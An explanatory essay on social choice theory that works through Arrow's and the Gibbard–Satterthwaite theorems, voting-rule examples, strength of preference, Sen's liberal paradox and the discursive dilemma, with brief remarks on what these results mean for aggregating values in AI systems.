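# Why social choice theory is hard to apply to real decisions, and what it offers to institutional design and AI

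## What social choice theory proves, and what it assumes

Social choice theory is the study of procedures that turn the votes, preferences or judgments of many people into one collective result, such as a winner, a ranking or a verdict. The best-known early work comes from eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about how to pick a winner from more than two candidates. The modern field dates from the mid-twentieth century, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow listed properties one might want a method to have and asked which methods have all of them, whereas earlier writers had studied the properties of particular voting methods.

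Arrow proved that no method meets all his conditions when there are three or more options, and scholars have argued ever since about what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts that the political scientist William Riker read the result as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible, while the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen took it to show that people's rankings alone carry too little information for good social decisions. Most theorists today draw less dramatic conclusions and study the trade-offs between properties. Judging between these readings requires knowing exactly what the theorems state and what they assume, and a small election illustrates much of both.

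### One set of ballots, three winners

Suppose 100 voters rank three options, L, C and R, which might be a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | L | C | R |
| 35 | R | C | L |
| 25 | C | R | L |

A list of every person's preferences over the options, like this one, is called a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns any profile into a collective choice or ranking. Here is how four well-known rules work on this profile.

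Plurality looks only at first places. L has 40, R has 35 and C has 25, so L wins.

Instant-runoff voting (called ranked-choice voting in the United States) eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers that candidate's ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating until someone has a majority. C is eliminated, all 25 of C's ballots go to R, and R beats L by 60 to 40.

Under the Borda count, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, and the highest total wins. C gets 40 points from the first group, 35 from the second and 50 from the third, so it wins with 125 points to R's 95 and L's 80.

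The last method compares the options two at a time by majority vote. C beats L by 60 to 40 and R by 65 to 35. This makes C a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option head to head.

So the same ballots produce three different winners. Plurality gives the worst result by the majority's preferences. Its order of finish (L, R, C) is the exact reverse of the majority order (C, R, L), and 60 of the 100 voters put its winner last. The Borda count and the head-to-head votes happen to agree here, but they don't always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38 but loses to the runner-up head to head, by 10 votes to 11. Borda's defenders and Condorcet's defenders still disagree about who should win such an election.

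If R withdraws, the 35 voters who ranked R first vote for C, their second choice, so C beats L by 60 to 40 under plurality. The winner changes from L to C because a losing candidate left, although no voter changed their ranking of L and C. Instant-runoff voting has the same problem, because its winner changes from R to C if L withdraws.

Head-to-head majorities look better here. A Condorcet winner stays a Condorcet winner whichever of the losers drops out. The difficulty is that there may be no such option. Condorcet's own example needs only three voters:

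- voter 1 ranks A, B, C
- voter 2 ranks B, C, A
- voter 3 ranks C, A, B

Three voters each rank options A, B and C. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority preferences form a circle and don't give the group a ranking, even though every voter has one. This is called a *majority cycle*.

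### Arrow's theorem

Arrow showed in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) that no aggregation rule can avoid such cycles and also meet a few general requirements. These requirements are usually called *axioms*, which is slightly misleading, because they are properties that someone demands of a rule. Arrow himself described his as value judgments open to question.

The setting is a finite group of people, numbered $1$ to $n$, and a set $X$ of options. $xR_iy$ means that person $i$ ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, and $xP_iy$ means that $i$ strictly prefers $x$ to $y$. A rule $f$ takes the profile $\langle R_1,\dots,R_n\rangle$ and returns a collective relation $R$, with strict part $P$. The list of conditions has become standard since Arrow's day, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives it as follows.

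- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever people happen to prefer. In symbols, $f$ has a value for every list $\langle R_1,\dots,R_n\rangle$ of orderings of $X$, ties allowed.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. For all $x,y,z$, either $xRy$ or $yRx$; and if $xRy$ and $yRz$, then $xRz$.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group. If $xP_iy$ for every $i$, then $xPy$.
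- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Take two profiles $\langle R_i\rangle$ and $\langle R^*_i\rangle$ in which each person ranks $x$ against $y$ the same way, so that for every $i$, $xR_iy \Leftrightarrow xR^*_iy$ and $yR_ix \Leftrightarrow yR^*_ix$. Then $xRy \Leftrightarrow xR^*y$.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody's strict preferences always prevail. There is no person $d$ such that, at every profile and for all $x$ and $y$, $xP_dy$ implies $xPy$.

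Arrow's theorem is that if $X$ has more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that, with at least three options and two people, any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator.

Head-to-head majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails in the three-voter cycle. Most familiar voting rules instead violate independence, a condition people often misread. R's withdrawal, described above, resembles a violation but isn't one, because Arrow's framework fixes the set of options and varies only the preferences. Plurality violates independence even with R still on the ballot. If the 35 voters who ranked R, C, L change to C, L, R, every voter still ranks C and L in the same order, but plurality goes from placing L above C by 40 votes to 25 to placing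 C above L by 60 to 40. The Borda count also violates independence. If those 35 voters switch from R, C, L to R, L, C instead, C drops from 125 points to 90 and falls below R, which still has 95, although no voter has changed how they rank C and R relative to each other.

Arrow is partly to blame for the confusion. He motivated the condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their ballots, and argued that the choice should then be made by striking the dead candidate's name from each ballot. But in that example, an option disappears while everyone's preferences stay the same. Some later writers concluded that he had mixed up two different conditions, and others have defended him.

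A standard proof that these five mild demands conflict relies on decisive groups. A group is *decisive* for A over B if the collective ranking puts A over B whenever all the group's members do. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) and *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) both give this proof, which has two steps.

The first step shows that a group decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair. Suppose a group G is decisive for A over B, and everyone in G ranks A above B and B above C, while everyone else puts B on top and ranks A and C in any order. The collective ranking then places A above B because G is decisive, and B above C by unanimity. It must be an ordering, so it also places A above C. By independence, this result depends only on how individuals rank A and C, and those outside G could rank them either way. G is therefore decisive for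 A over C as well. Repeating the argument with the options in other roles extends this to every pair.

The second step shows that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose we split such a group into two parts. The first part ranks A, B, C, the second ranks B, C, A, and everyone else ranks C, A, B. (This is Condorcet's cycle with blocs in place of single voters.) Both parts prefer B to C, so B stands above C in the collective ranking. If A stands above C, the first part has prevailed against everyone else, since only its members prefer A to C. If A does not stand above C, then B stands above A, and the second part has prevailed against everyone else, since only its members prefer B to A. By the spreading argument, a part that prevails against everyone else on one pair is decisive over every pair, so one of the two parts is decisive.

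The unanimity condition makes the whole population a decisive group. When a decisive group of two or more people is split in two, one of the parts is also decisive. Because the population is finite, repeated splitting ends with a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

The proof also shows a tension between two of the conditions. Independence requires the rule to compare each pair of options separately, while the ordering condition requires those comparisons to form a consistent ranking. Relaxing the ordering condition slightly does not help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only strict collective preference has to be transitive, every rule that meets the remaining conditions gives power to an oligarchy, meaning a group that prevails when its members agree and in which each member can block a strict collective preference that runs against their own.

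### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's conditions concern rankings and take people's preferences as known. A second theorem, which Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, concerns rules that pick a single winner from the ballots people choose to submit. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In symbols, let $f(R_i,R_{-i})$ be the winner when person $i$ reports the true ranking $R_i$ and the others report $R_{-i}$. The rule is manipulable, the opposite of strategyproof, if for some profile, some $i$ and some false ranking $R_i'$,

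$$f(R_i',R_{-i})\;P_i\;f(R_i,R_{-i}).$$

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give nearly the smallest possible example of manipulation. Three voters use plurality, with ties going to the option earlier in the alphabet. One voter ranks *a* first, another ranks *b* first, and the third prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. If the third voter honestly votes for *c*, all three options tie and *a*, that voter's last choice, wins. Voting for *b* instead elects *b*, which the voter prefers to *a*.

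The theorem generalises the example. Consider any rule that accepts every possible profile of rankings, uses no chance and always returns exactly one winner. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the result as three possibilities, at least one of which must hold:

- the rule is manipulable;
- the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes;
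- no more than two outcomes are possible at all.

The last possibility matters because majority voting between two options is strategyproof. The exclusion of chance also matters, because electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot gives nobody a reason to lie, and nobody is a dictator before the draw. Few communities would want to govern themselves this way, however.

The two theorems are closely related. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves the second using steps much like the two above, in which a decisive group first extends its power and then shrinks.

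### What "impossible" means

Both results show that each rule breaks a condition at some possible profile or between some pair of profiles. They do not show that such profiles are common, or that they ever occur in practice. Arrow made this point about majority voting in his original paper, where he wrote that "the paradox need not occur".

Three voters who rank three options without ties can produce 216 different profiles, and only 12 of them contain a majority cycle. Arrow's theorem would still be true if those 12 never occurred in a real committee. How often real voters produce cycles is an empirical question that no proof from axioms can answer.

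Arrow's theorem also doesn't measure how badly a rule fails. Plurality and the Borda count both violate independence, but in the example above, plurality elects the candidate whom 60 voters rank last, while the Borda count elects the candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. The theorem proves only that no rule meets all of its conditions, so it doesn't imply that all voting rules are equally arbitrary.

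Arrow's theorem also depends heavily on the requirement that a rule work for *every* profile. The voters in the example have *single-peaked preferences*: the options lie on a line, here L, C, R, and each person likes options less the further they lie to either side of their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot arise among such voters, and that with an odd number of them the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. (With 100 voters there are two in the middle, but both favour C, so C is still the Condorcet winner.) On profiles like these, head-to-head voting meets the rest of Arrow's conditions. Arrow knew this. He insisted on keeping his other conditions and concluded that the way out was to assume that people's values are similar enough to exclude the profiles that cause trouble.

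### What the model takes as given

Everything so far starts from a tidy situation, which the theorems need in order to be theorems at all.

The formal definition of a rule assumes a fixed group of people, so majority rule among two people and majority rule among three are different mathematical objects. The options are also fixed. They are mutually exclusive and set before anyone reports a preference, and nobody adds, removes or splits one. These assumptions do little to limit the negative results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if no good rule exists for one occasion with known voters and candidates, there is presumably none for a series of elections in which both keep changing. The assumptions limit positive advice more, because a proof that a rule behaves well with one list of options doesn't show how it behaves with another.

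Social choice theory assumes that each voter has a complete ranking of the options, possibly with ties, before the procedure begins. Arrow's theorem also assumes that these are the voters' true rankings. The rankings don't record strength of feeling, so a voter who slightly prefers L to C looks the same as one who prefers L and dreads C. Arrow left strength out on purpose because he thought that an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person gains or loses more than another, had no meaning. Sen later showed that if we can meaningfully compare people's levels of welfare, or the sizes of their gains and losses, then some rules satisfy the counterparts of all Arrow's conditions.

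Arrow's model assumes a single decision. He could assume this because his options were complete states of society, each describing who has what, who does which work and even how many statues of famous men are built. Each option therefore already includes any connections between issues. This works in theory, but ten separate yes-or-no questions make 1,024 combined options, and the model assumes that every voter has ranked them all.

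Finally, the theory assumes that somebody has already accepted the rule. *Voting Methods* frames the problem as how a central authority should combine the opinions of a group, much as most of the literature does. This assumes that the authority exists, that it will apply whichever rule the analysis recommends, and that the losers will abide by the result. Each of these assumptions sometimes fails in practice, and a rule chosen for its good properties in the model may not keep them when that happens.

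## Who is counted, what the options are, and what people are asked

Before anyone can apply an aggregation rule, somebody has to decide who votes, which options they compare and what they write on the ballot. Real disputes are often about who may vote or what is on the ballot, and changing either can change the winner even when everybody accepts the rule.

### The electorate

In the 100-voter election above, L loses to both C and R by 60 to 40 in head-to-head votes, and C wins. Suppose 25 more people live just outside the boundary and all of them rank L, C, R. If they vote too, L beats both C and R by 65 to 60, so L wins.

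A majority vote cannot settle whether to admit these people, because the result depends on who takes part in it. Suppose each person votes for whichever electorate would elect the candidate they prefer. If only the original 100 vote, the 60 who prefer C to L keep the outsiders out. If all 125 vote, the 65 who prefer L to C let them in. Either way, the electorate votes to keep its own membership.

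Other rules also leave open who should be counted, and so does the best-known formal argument for majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when people change their votes. A rule can treat all voters alike whether there are 100 of them or 125, so the theorem does not determine who should have a vote.

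Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, describe a regress that many theorists find embarrassing for democracy. If the people entitled to decide must themselves be chosen democratically, then an earlier group must have chosen them, a still earlier group must have chosen that one, and so on. The same difficulty arises in politics, where sincere democrats can disagree about who should decide Northern Ireland's status. An old-style unionist may think that a referendum across the whole United Kingdom is the democratic way to settle it, while an Irish nationalist sees the United Kingdom's borders as a kind of international gerrymander.

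One way to stop the regress is to defend a criterion by moral argument instead of voting on it, such as giving a vote to everyone a decision affects, or to everyone it coerces. The electorate then depends on the issue. A town's residents may be the right people to set library hours, but they may not be the right people to decide alone on a factory whose smoke drifts over the next town. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that anyone who draws the boundaries of a democracy has to consider together where and to whom its decisions apply, who may take part, and which issues it may decide. Developers who ask whose values an AI system should follow face a version of the same problem.

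### The list of options

Somebody also has to draft the options. R's withdrawal changed the plurality winner in the original election, and adding options can do the same. Suppose a drafter adds two slightly worse versions of L, called L2 and L3, and every voter ranks them directly below L. Theorists call options *clones* when they are so alike that people rank them next to each other. Before the change, C led L under the Borda count by 125 points to 80. With five options on the ballot, L wins by 280 points to C's 245, even though 60 of the 100 voters still prefer C to L. The copies give L two extra points on every ballot, but they give C two extra points only on the 60 ballots that rank C above L.

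Under plurality, adding a copy of an option can make that option lose. If the drafter adds one copy of L and half of L's 40 supporters prefer it to the original, the two versions get 20 votes each and R wins with 35. Head-to-head majority voting avoids both problems here, since C still beats every other option. But under many rules, whoever writes the list of options can influence the result without changing any ballots, and has even more influence if they also control the order of votes.

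Arrow's independence condition takes the list of options as fixed, so it offers no protection against whoever drafts it. It does raise the question of which options matter when comparing two others. In 1963 Arrow defended the condition by arguing that nobody can observe preferences for options that are not available. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that the condition excludes far more than preferences for unavailable options. In the American presidential election of 2000, nobody needed to know how voters ranked Abraham Lincoln to compare George W. Bush with Al Gore. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and independence excludes voters' opinions of him from that comparison even though they were as observable as any others.

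### Rankings that people may not have

Real voters sometimes leave options unranked, and election officials need a rule for counting the blanks. Instant-runoff voting elects R in the original election because the ballots of C's 25 supporters pass to R. If those voters list only C, their ballots drop out when C is eliminated, and L, their last choice, beats R by 40 to 35.

In other cases, leaving blanks pays. Nurmi (2010), in *Applied Social Choice*, gives an example with 19 voters:

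| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | D, B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | A, D, C, B |
| 3 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |

The rule here is min-max, which elects the option whose lowest vote total across its head-to-head comparisons is highest. B's lowest total is 8 (against D), C's is 7, A's is 6 and D's is 5, so B wins. The four voters who rank C first and B third can get C elected by listing only C. Their ballots then no longer count for B against D, so B's lowest total falls to 4 and C wins with 7.

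The result also depends on how officials count blanks. Nurmi assumes that a voter who leaves two options unranked gives neither a vote when those two are compared. If each got half a vote instead, C and D would tie with 7 votes each. The example is artificial and shows only that such cases are possible, not how often real voters face them.

People also form their views during a decision, which may be an advantage. The political theorist David Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion can make people's preferences single-peaked, which would rule out majority cycles. Christian List and John Dryzek argued in 2003 that discussion can help even if it doesn't achieve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later evidence from List and colleagues that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked.

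More fundamentally, a thoughtful person may have no ranking to report. Nurmi imagines an official who must judge three universities, A, B and C, to decide their future funding. The official gives roughly equal weight to research, teaching and outside impact.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A | B | C |
| Teaching | B | C | A |
| Outside impact | C | A | B |

Suppose the official compares universities two at a time and prefers the one that does better on more criteria. A beats B on research and impact, B beats C on research and teaching, and C beats A on teaching and impact. The official therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This is Condorcet's cycle in one person's preferences, with criteria in place of voters, and Nurmi sees nothing unreasonable in it. May offered the same explanation in 1954 for why people in experiments often gave cyclic answers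 when they compared options two at a time.

The philosopher Susan Hurley considered a similar problem with moral values as the criteria and denied that Arrow's theorem applies. She argued that a method for weighing moral values need not work for every possible profile, because each value ranks the options in only one way, whereas a person might have ranked them differently. Her argument doesn't remove the official's cycle, though, because the one profile in the table is enough to produce it.

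More information might remove the cycle. Suppose the scores for A, B and C are 90, 50 and 40 on research, 50, 60 and 55 on teaching, and 55, 50 and 60 on impact. The order on each criterion is the same as before, but A now has the highest total, with 195 points to B's 160 and C's 155. Adding the scores makes sense only if a point is worth the same on every criterion. An official who can't make that judgment still has to divide the money despite the cycle.

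Nurmi considers two ways of changing what people report. One is to ask for less than a ranking, for instance only each person's best option in each set. Suppose three people choose *x*, *y* and *z* respectively when all three options are available, but a majority picks *x* when the choice is only between *x* and *y* or only between *x* and *z*. Majority rule then selects *x* from both pairs but nothing from the full set. Plurality rule produces a three-way tie in the full set, which includes *z* even though *z* loses to *x* when only those two are available. Asking for less therefore brings its own inconsistencies. Nurmi also suggests asking for more than a ranking, namely how strongly people feel or how good they think each option is.

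### Strength of preference

Arrow left out how strongly people feel because a rule could use this information only by comparing that strength between people. He thought it made no sense to add magnitudes in different people's minds, so he saw no use for such data even if someone could collect them.

Sen extended the model in 1970 so that others could test this position. In his version, each person $i$ has a welfare function that assigns a number $W_i(x)$ to every option $x$, and a rule turns these functions into a collective ranking. The numbers depend on a choice of scale, as temperatures do, so Sen specified which changes of scale leave the information the same and required a rule to give the same ranking before and after any such change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main cases. In the table, $\phi$ stands for any increasing function, and $a$ and $a_i$ are positive.

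| What the numbers record | Changes of scale that lose nothing | Rule that meets Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order of the options (ordinal) | $W_i^*=\phi_i(W_i)$ | None |
| The relative size of each person's own gains and losses (cardinal) | $W_i^*=a_iW_i+b_i$ | None |
| Ordinal, with levels comparable between people | $W_i^*=\phi(W_i)$ | Maximin |
| Cardinal, with gains and losses comparable between people | $W_i^*=aW_i+b_i$ | Utilitarian sum |
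| Ordinal, with a zero that means the same for everyone | $W_i^*=\phi_i(W_i)$, where $\phi_i(0)=0$ | Head count |

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when the strength of each person's preferences is measured, as long as those strengths cannot be compared between people. Some comparison between people makes good rules possible, and the kind of comparison determines which rules are available.

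Suppose policy X gives three people welfare levels of 10, 6 and 2, while policy Y gives them 7, 5 and 4. Their rankings show only that two of them prefer X and one prefers Y. The *utilitarian* rule adds up welfare and picks X, by 18 to 16. *Maximin* compares only the welfare of the worst-off person under each policy and picks Y, because 4 is more than 2. A *head-count* rule minimises the number of people below a threshold and breaks ties using one fixed person's preference. If the threshold is 3, X leaves one person below it and Y leaves nobody, so Y wins.

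Changing the same numbers shows why the two rules require different information. If we add 10 to the third person's welfare under both policies, everyone's gains and losses stay the same and the sum still favours X by 2, but the lowest level is now 6 under X and 5 under Y, so maximin switches to X. If we instead lower the original 10 to 7.5 and leave the other numbers as they were, the order of all six levels is unchanged and maximin still picks Y, but the sum switches to Y, by 16 to 15.5. Maximin is therefore meaningful only if we can compare people's welfare levels, and the utilitarian sum only if we can compare their gains and losses.

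If both kinds of comparison are meaningful, a few further conditions leave only two types of rule, as Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978. One is essentially the utilitarian sum. The other is leximin, which refines maximin by breaking ties according to the welfare of the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The conditions include treating people equally and not always letting whoever will be best off anyway get their way. With enough information, Arrow's impossibility no longer holds, but the old ethical dispute remains over whether to add up welfare or put the worst-off first.

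Whether we can compare how well off different people are depends on what we measure. If we measure private feelings, comparisons are hard to justify. If we measure the satisfaction of desires, we could treat everyone's most preferred option as equally good for them, but then someone who is content with cheap food and has it counts as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar and has it. Resources are easier to compare, and comparing them raises weaker moral objections.

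Election officials can collect richer information by having voters grade the options instead of ranking them. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed ordering options by their median grade, so that an option with the grades A, B, B, E and E gets a B. With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions as other theorists have rewritten them for grades. But it works only if a grade means the same thing to every voter. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if some voters grade much more harshly than others, a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies. In a 2012 interview, Arrow described grading as a possibility that his theorem had not covered.

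### Fairness without comparing welfare

Many theorists concluded from Sen's work that good social choices always require interpersonal comparisons. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Social choice and just institutions*, rejects this and attributes the difficulty to Arrow's independence condition, which he considers unreasonable. He would let a rule use more facts about the options, including how people compare their own share with somebody else's.

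The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, share fruit. Option T is the same as option S except that one apple and one orange have moved from Bob to Ann.

| Option | Ann has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10 apples, 2 oranges | 3 apples, 11 oranges |
| T | 11 apples, 3 oranges | 2 apples, 10 oranges |

Both people want as much fruit as they can get, so Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S. Suppose Ann and Bob each consider the two baskets in S equally good. Then neither envies the other in S, but Bob envies Ann in T, so a rule that favours envy-free divisions ranks S above T. Suppose instead that each considers the two baskets in T equally good. Then Ann envies Bob in S and neither envies the other in T, so the same rule ranks T above S.

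Ann still prefers T and Bob still prefers S, so under independence the ranking cannot change. A rule that satisfies independence must ignore how they feel about swapping baskets, which someone would need to know to judge whether a division is fair. Nobody has to decide whether Ann is happier than Bob, because each person compares baskets by their own tastes. Fleurbaey replaces independence with a weaker condition that lets the ranking of two options also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of them. Some attractive rules satisfy this condition without comparing people's welfare.

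Fleurbaey wants to use this approach to design institutions that are as fair as real constraints allow, and he thinks it especially suits theories of justice that call for equality of resources. It is less obvious how to use it in an election, where voters do not hold separate shares they could swap. The approach also requires people to give opinions about divisions that nobody is proposing.

### Axioms and the content of the options

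The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Social Choice Theory: A Case of Moral Blindness*, objects to the whole field because its theorists rank options without saying what the options are. Suppose a group can murder everybody outside it (A), murder only the outsiders who are over six feet tall (B), or murder nobody (C), and every member ranks A first. The group should obviously choose C, even though unanimous support for A would seem to settle the matter if we didn't know what the options were. Caplan concludes that any rule with a different result is wrong.

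He directly attacks the axiom, from an older version of Arrow's theorem, that every collective ranking must be possible under some profile. The example succeeds against the unanimity condition in the standard version, which requires the group to rank A above C whenever all its members do. Sen, too, argued on moral grounds that even unanimous preferences may deserve less weight than this condition gives them.

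Arrow's other conditions leave more room for moral facts than Caplan allows. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and the group considers taking a little from Peter to give to Paul. Then suppose their fortunes are reversed and the group considers the same transfer. In both cases, Paul wants the transfer and Peter opposes it, so a rule that responds only to preferences has to treat the cases alike. But independence applies to each pair of options separately, so a rule that satisfies it may favour the transfer from rich to poor and reject the one from poor to rich. Real institutions often treat options differently because of what they are. For example, requiring a two-thirds jury vote to convict, and acquitting otherwise, supports the presumption of innocence but violates the equal treatment of options in May's theorem.

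Caplan's example also relies on a choice of electorate. The preference for murder is unanimous only because the victims have no vote. Giving them one would end the unanimity, but a majority could still vote to murder a minority.

According to Caplan, his colleague Alex Tabarrok suggested in reply that voting rules are for choosing among options that are already morally acceptable. Caplan accepts this but thinks that few options may remain, which would demote social choice theorists "from moral architects to moral interior decorators". That seems too pessimistic, since a city council can divide its budget in thousands of ways that wrong nobody, and its members will still disagree about which is best. Tabarrok's reply leaves a practical problem, because people also disagree about which options are acceptable, and somebody has to decide which to exclude.

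### Keeping choices out of the vote

Individual rights are one way to rule out options, and Sen showed in 1970 that even a very small amount of individual liberty can conflict with unanimity. His example has two men, called Lewd and Prude, and three options: Prude reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover* ($x$), Lewd reads it ($y$), or neither does ($z$).

Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read the book ($x$), his second is to read it himself ($y$), and his last is for nobody to read it ($z$). Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so, so his ranking is $z, x, y$. Suppose society lets each man decide whether he reads the book. The choice between $y$ and $z$ concerns only whether Lewd reads it, and he prefers to, so society ranks $y$ above $z$. The choice between $z$ and $x$ concerns only whether Prude reads it, and he prefers not to, so society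 ranks $z$ above $x$. But both men prefer $x$ to $y$, so unanimity requires society to rank $x$ above $y$, which completes a cycle.

Sen's *liberal paradox* shows that no aggregation rule can work for every combination of individual preferences, avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people each the final say over one pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the full statement. The theorem does not use independence, so the extra information that Fleurbaey would allow does not resolve the paradox.

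Some theorists respond by restricting which preference profiles are allowed. Lewd and Prude each have strong views about what the other reads, and the conflict can disappear among more tolerant people. But rights matter most when other people do want to interfere. Sen himself questioned unanimity, since the only support for $x$ over $y$ here comes from their preferences about each other's private lives.

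Other critics, among them Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, argue that Sen's condition misrepresents what a right is. On their view, a right to read gives a person control over an action and has nothing to do with how society ranks complete outcomes. If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Society no longer has to decide who reads it or rank the outcomes, so no cycle arises. The result is still $y$, although both men would have preferred $x$, so the conflict between liberty and unanimous preference remains.

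Constitutions use rights in much the same way, leaving certain choices to individuals whatever the majority wants. Somebody must first decide which choices those are, and people like Lewd and Prude may disagree about whether reading is one of them.

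## Decisions made up of several linked questions

Lewd and Prude each decided only whether to read the book himself, and they ended up with a combination that both liked less than another. Groups often have this problem, because few of their decisions are a single choice from a short list. A promotions committee has to judge whether a candidate is qualified, has enough experience and will work well with colleagues, and its decision on promotion should follow from those judgments. A city council votes on dozens of budget lines that draw on the same money. In such cases the answer to one question affects which answers to the others make sense, so a method that works well for each question can still produce a bad combination of answers.

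### A three-judge court

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable if and only if a contract forbade him to do something and he did it. A judge can think that he did it but that no contract forbade it.

| | Obligation? | Did it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
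| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the majority answers in the last row contradict it. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes only on the conclusion.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this conflict, which lawyers call the *doctrinal paradox*, in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces similar observations to the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson in 1837. The philosopher Philip Pettit renamed it the *discursive dilemma* because the conflict doesn't depend on legal doctrine. It can arise whenever three or more people vote on statements that constrain one another, including written principles for an AI model.

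List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example with an even sharper conflict. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device that prevents electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

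### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. In their model, at least two people judge a set of propositions that includes $P$, $Q$, "$P$ and $Q$", and the negation of each. Each person's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts any proposition in the set that follows from the others they accept). A rule turns these individual sets of judgments into a collective set. The theorem uses three conditions:

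- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual sets.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. In symbols, let $\delta_i(\phi)$ be 1 if person $i$ accepts $\phi$ and 0 otherwise. There is a single function $f$ such that, for every $\phi$, the group accepts $\phi$ exactly when $f(\delta_1(\phi),\dots,\delta_n(\phi))=1$.

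No rule meets all three conditions and always produces collective judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The court example proves this for three people. Let $P$ be the obligation and $Q$ the act. Two judges accept $P$, two accept $Q$ and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "$P$ and $Q$", which implies $P$, a proposition it has rejected.

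The proof extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both premises and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the three still have equal support. With an even number of judges, suppose half accept both premises and half reject both. Then "$P$ and $Q$" and its negation have equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

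Systematicity is the most demanding condition. It resembles Arrow's independence condition but also requires the same standard for every proposition. Later theorists obtained similar results from weaker conditions. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows from one of these results when the propositions have the form "A is better than B", and Condorcet's cycle is then another case of inconsistent majority judgments.

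Linked questions don't always cause this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that majorities can contradict themselves only if the agenda contains three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were removed. Two majority judgments can never contradict each other, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to hold both views. But three majorities may have no member in common, so their judgments can be inconsistent even if each person's views are consistent.

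### Premises, conclusions and other ways out

Voting on the premises gives the court a verdict with reasons that support it. But the judges must first agree which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about this. A member of a promotions committee may be surer that a candidate deserves promotion than about whether the candidate meets any particular criterion. Premise voting also gives people a reason to misreport their views. For example, Judge 2 thinks the defendant should win, and can secure that verdict by falsely voting that there was no obligation, since the obligation is then rejected by two votes to one.

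Voting only on the conclusion removes that temptation for judges who care only about the verdict, but it leaves the court with no common view on whether there was an obligation or whether the defendant did the act. This is a serious drawback for a court whose reasons guide later cases, though a minor one for a prize jury.

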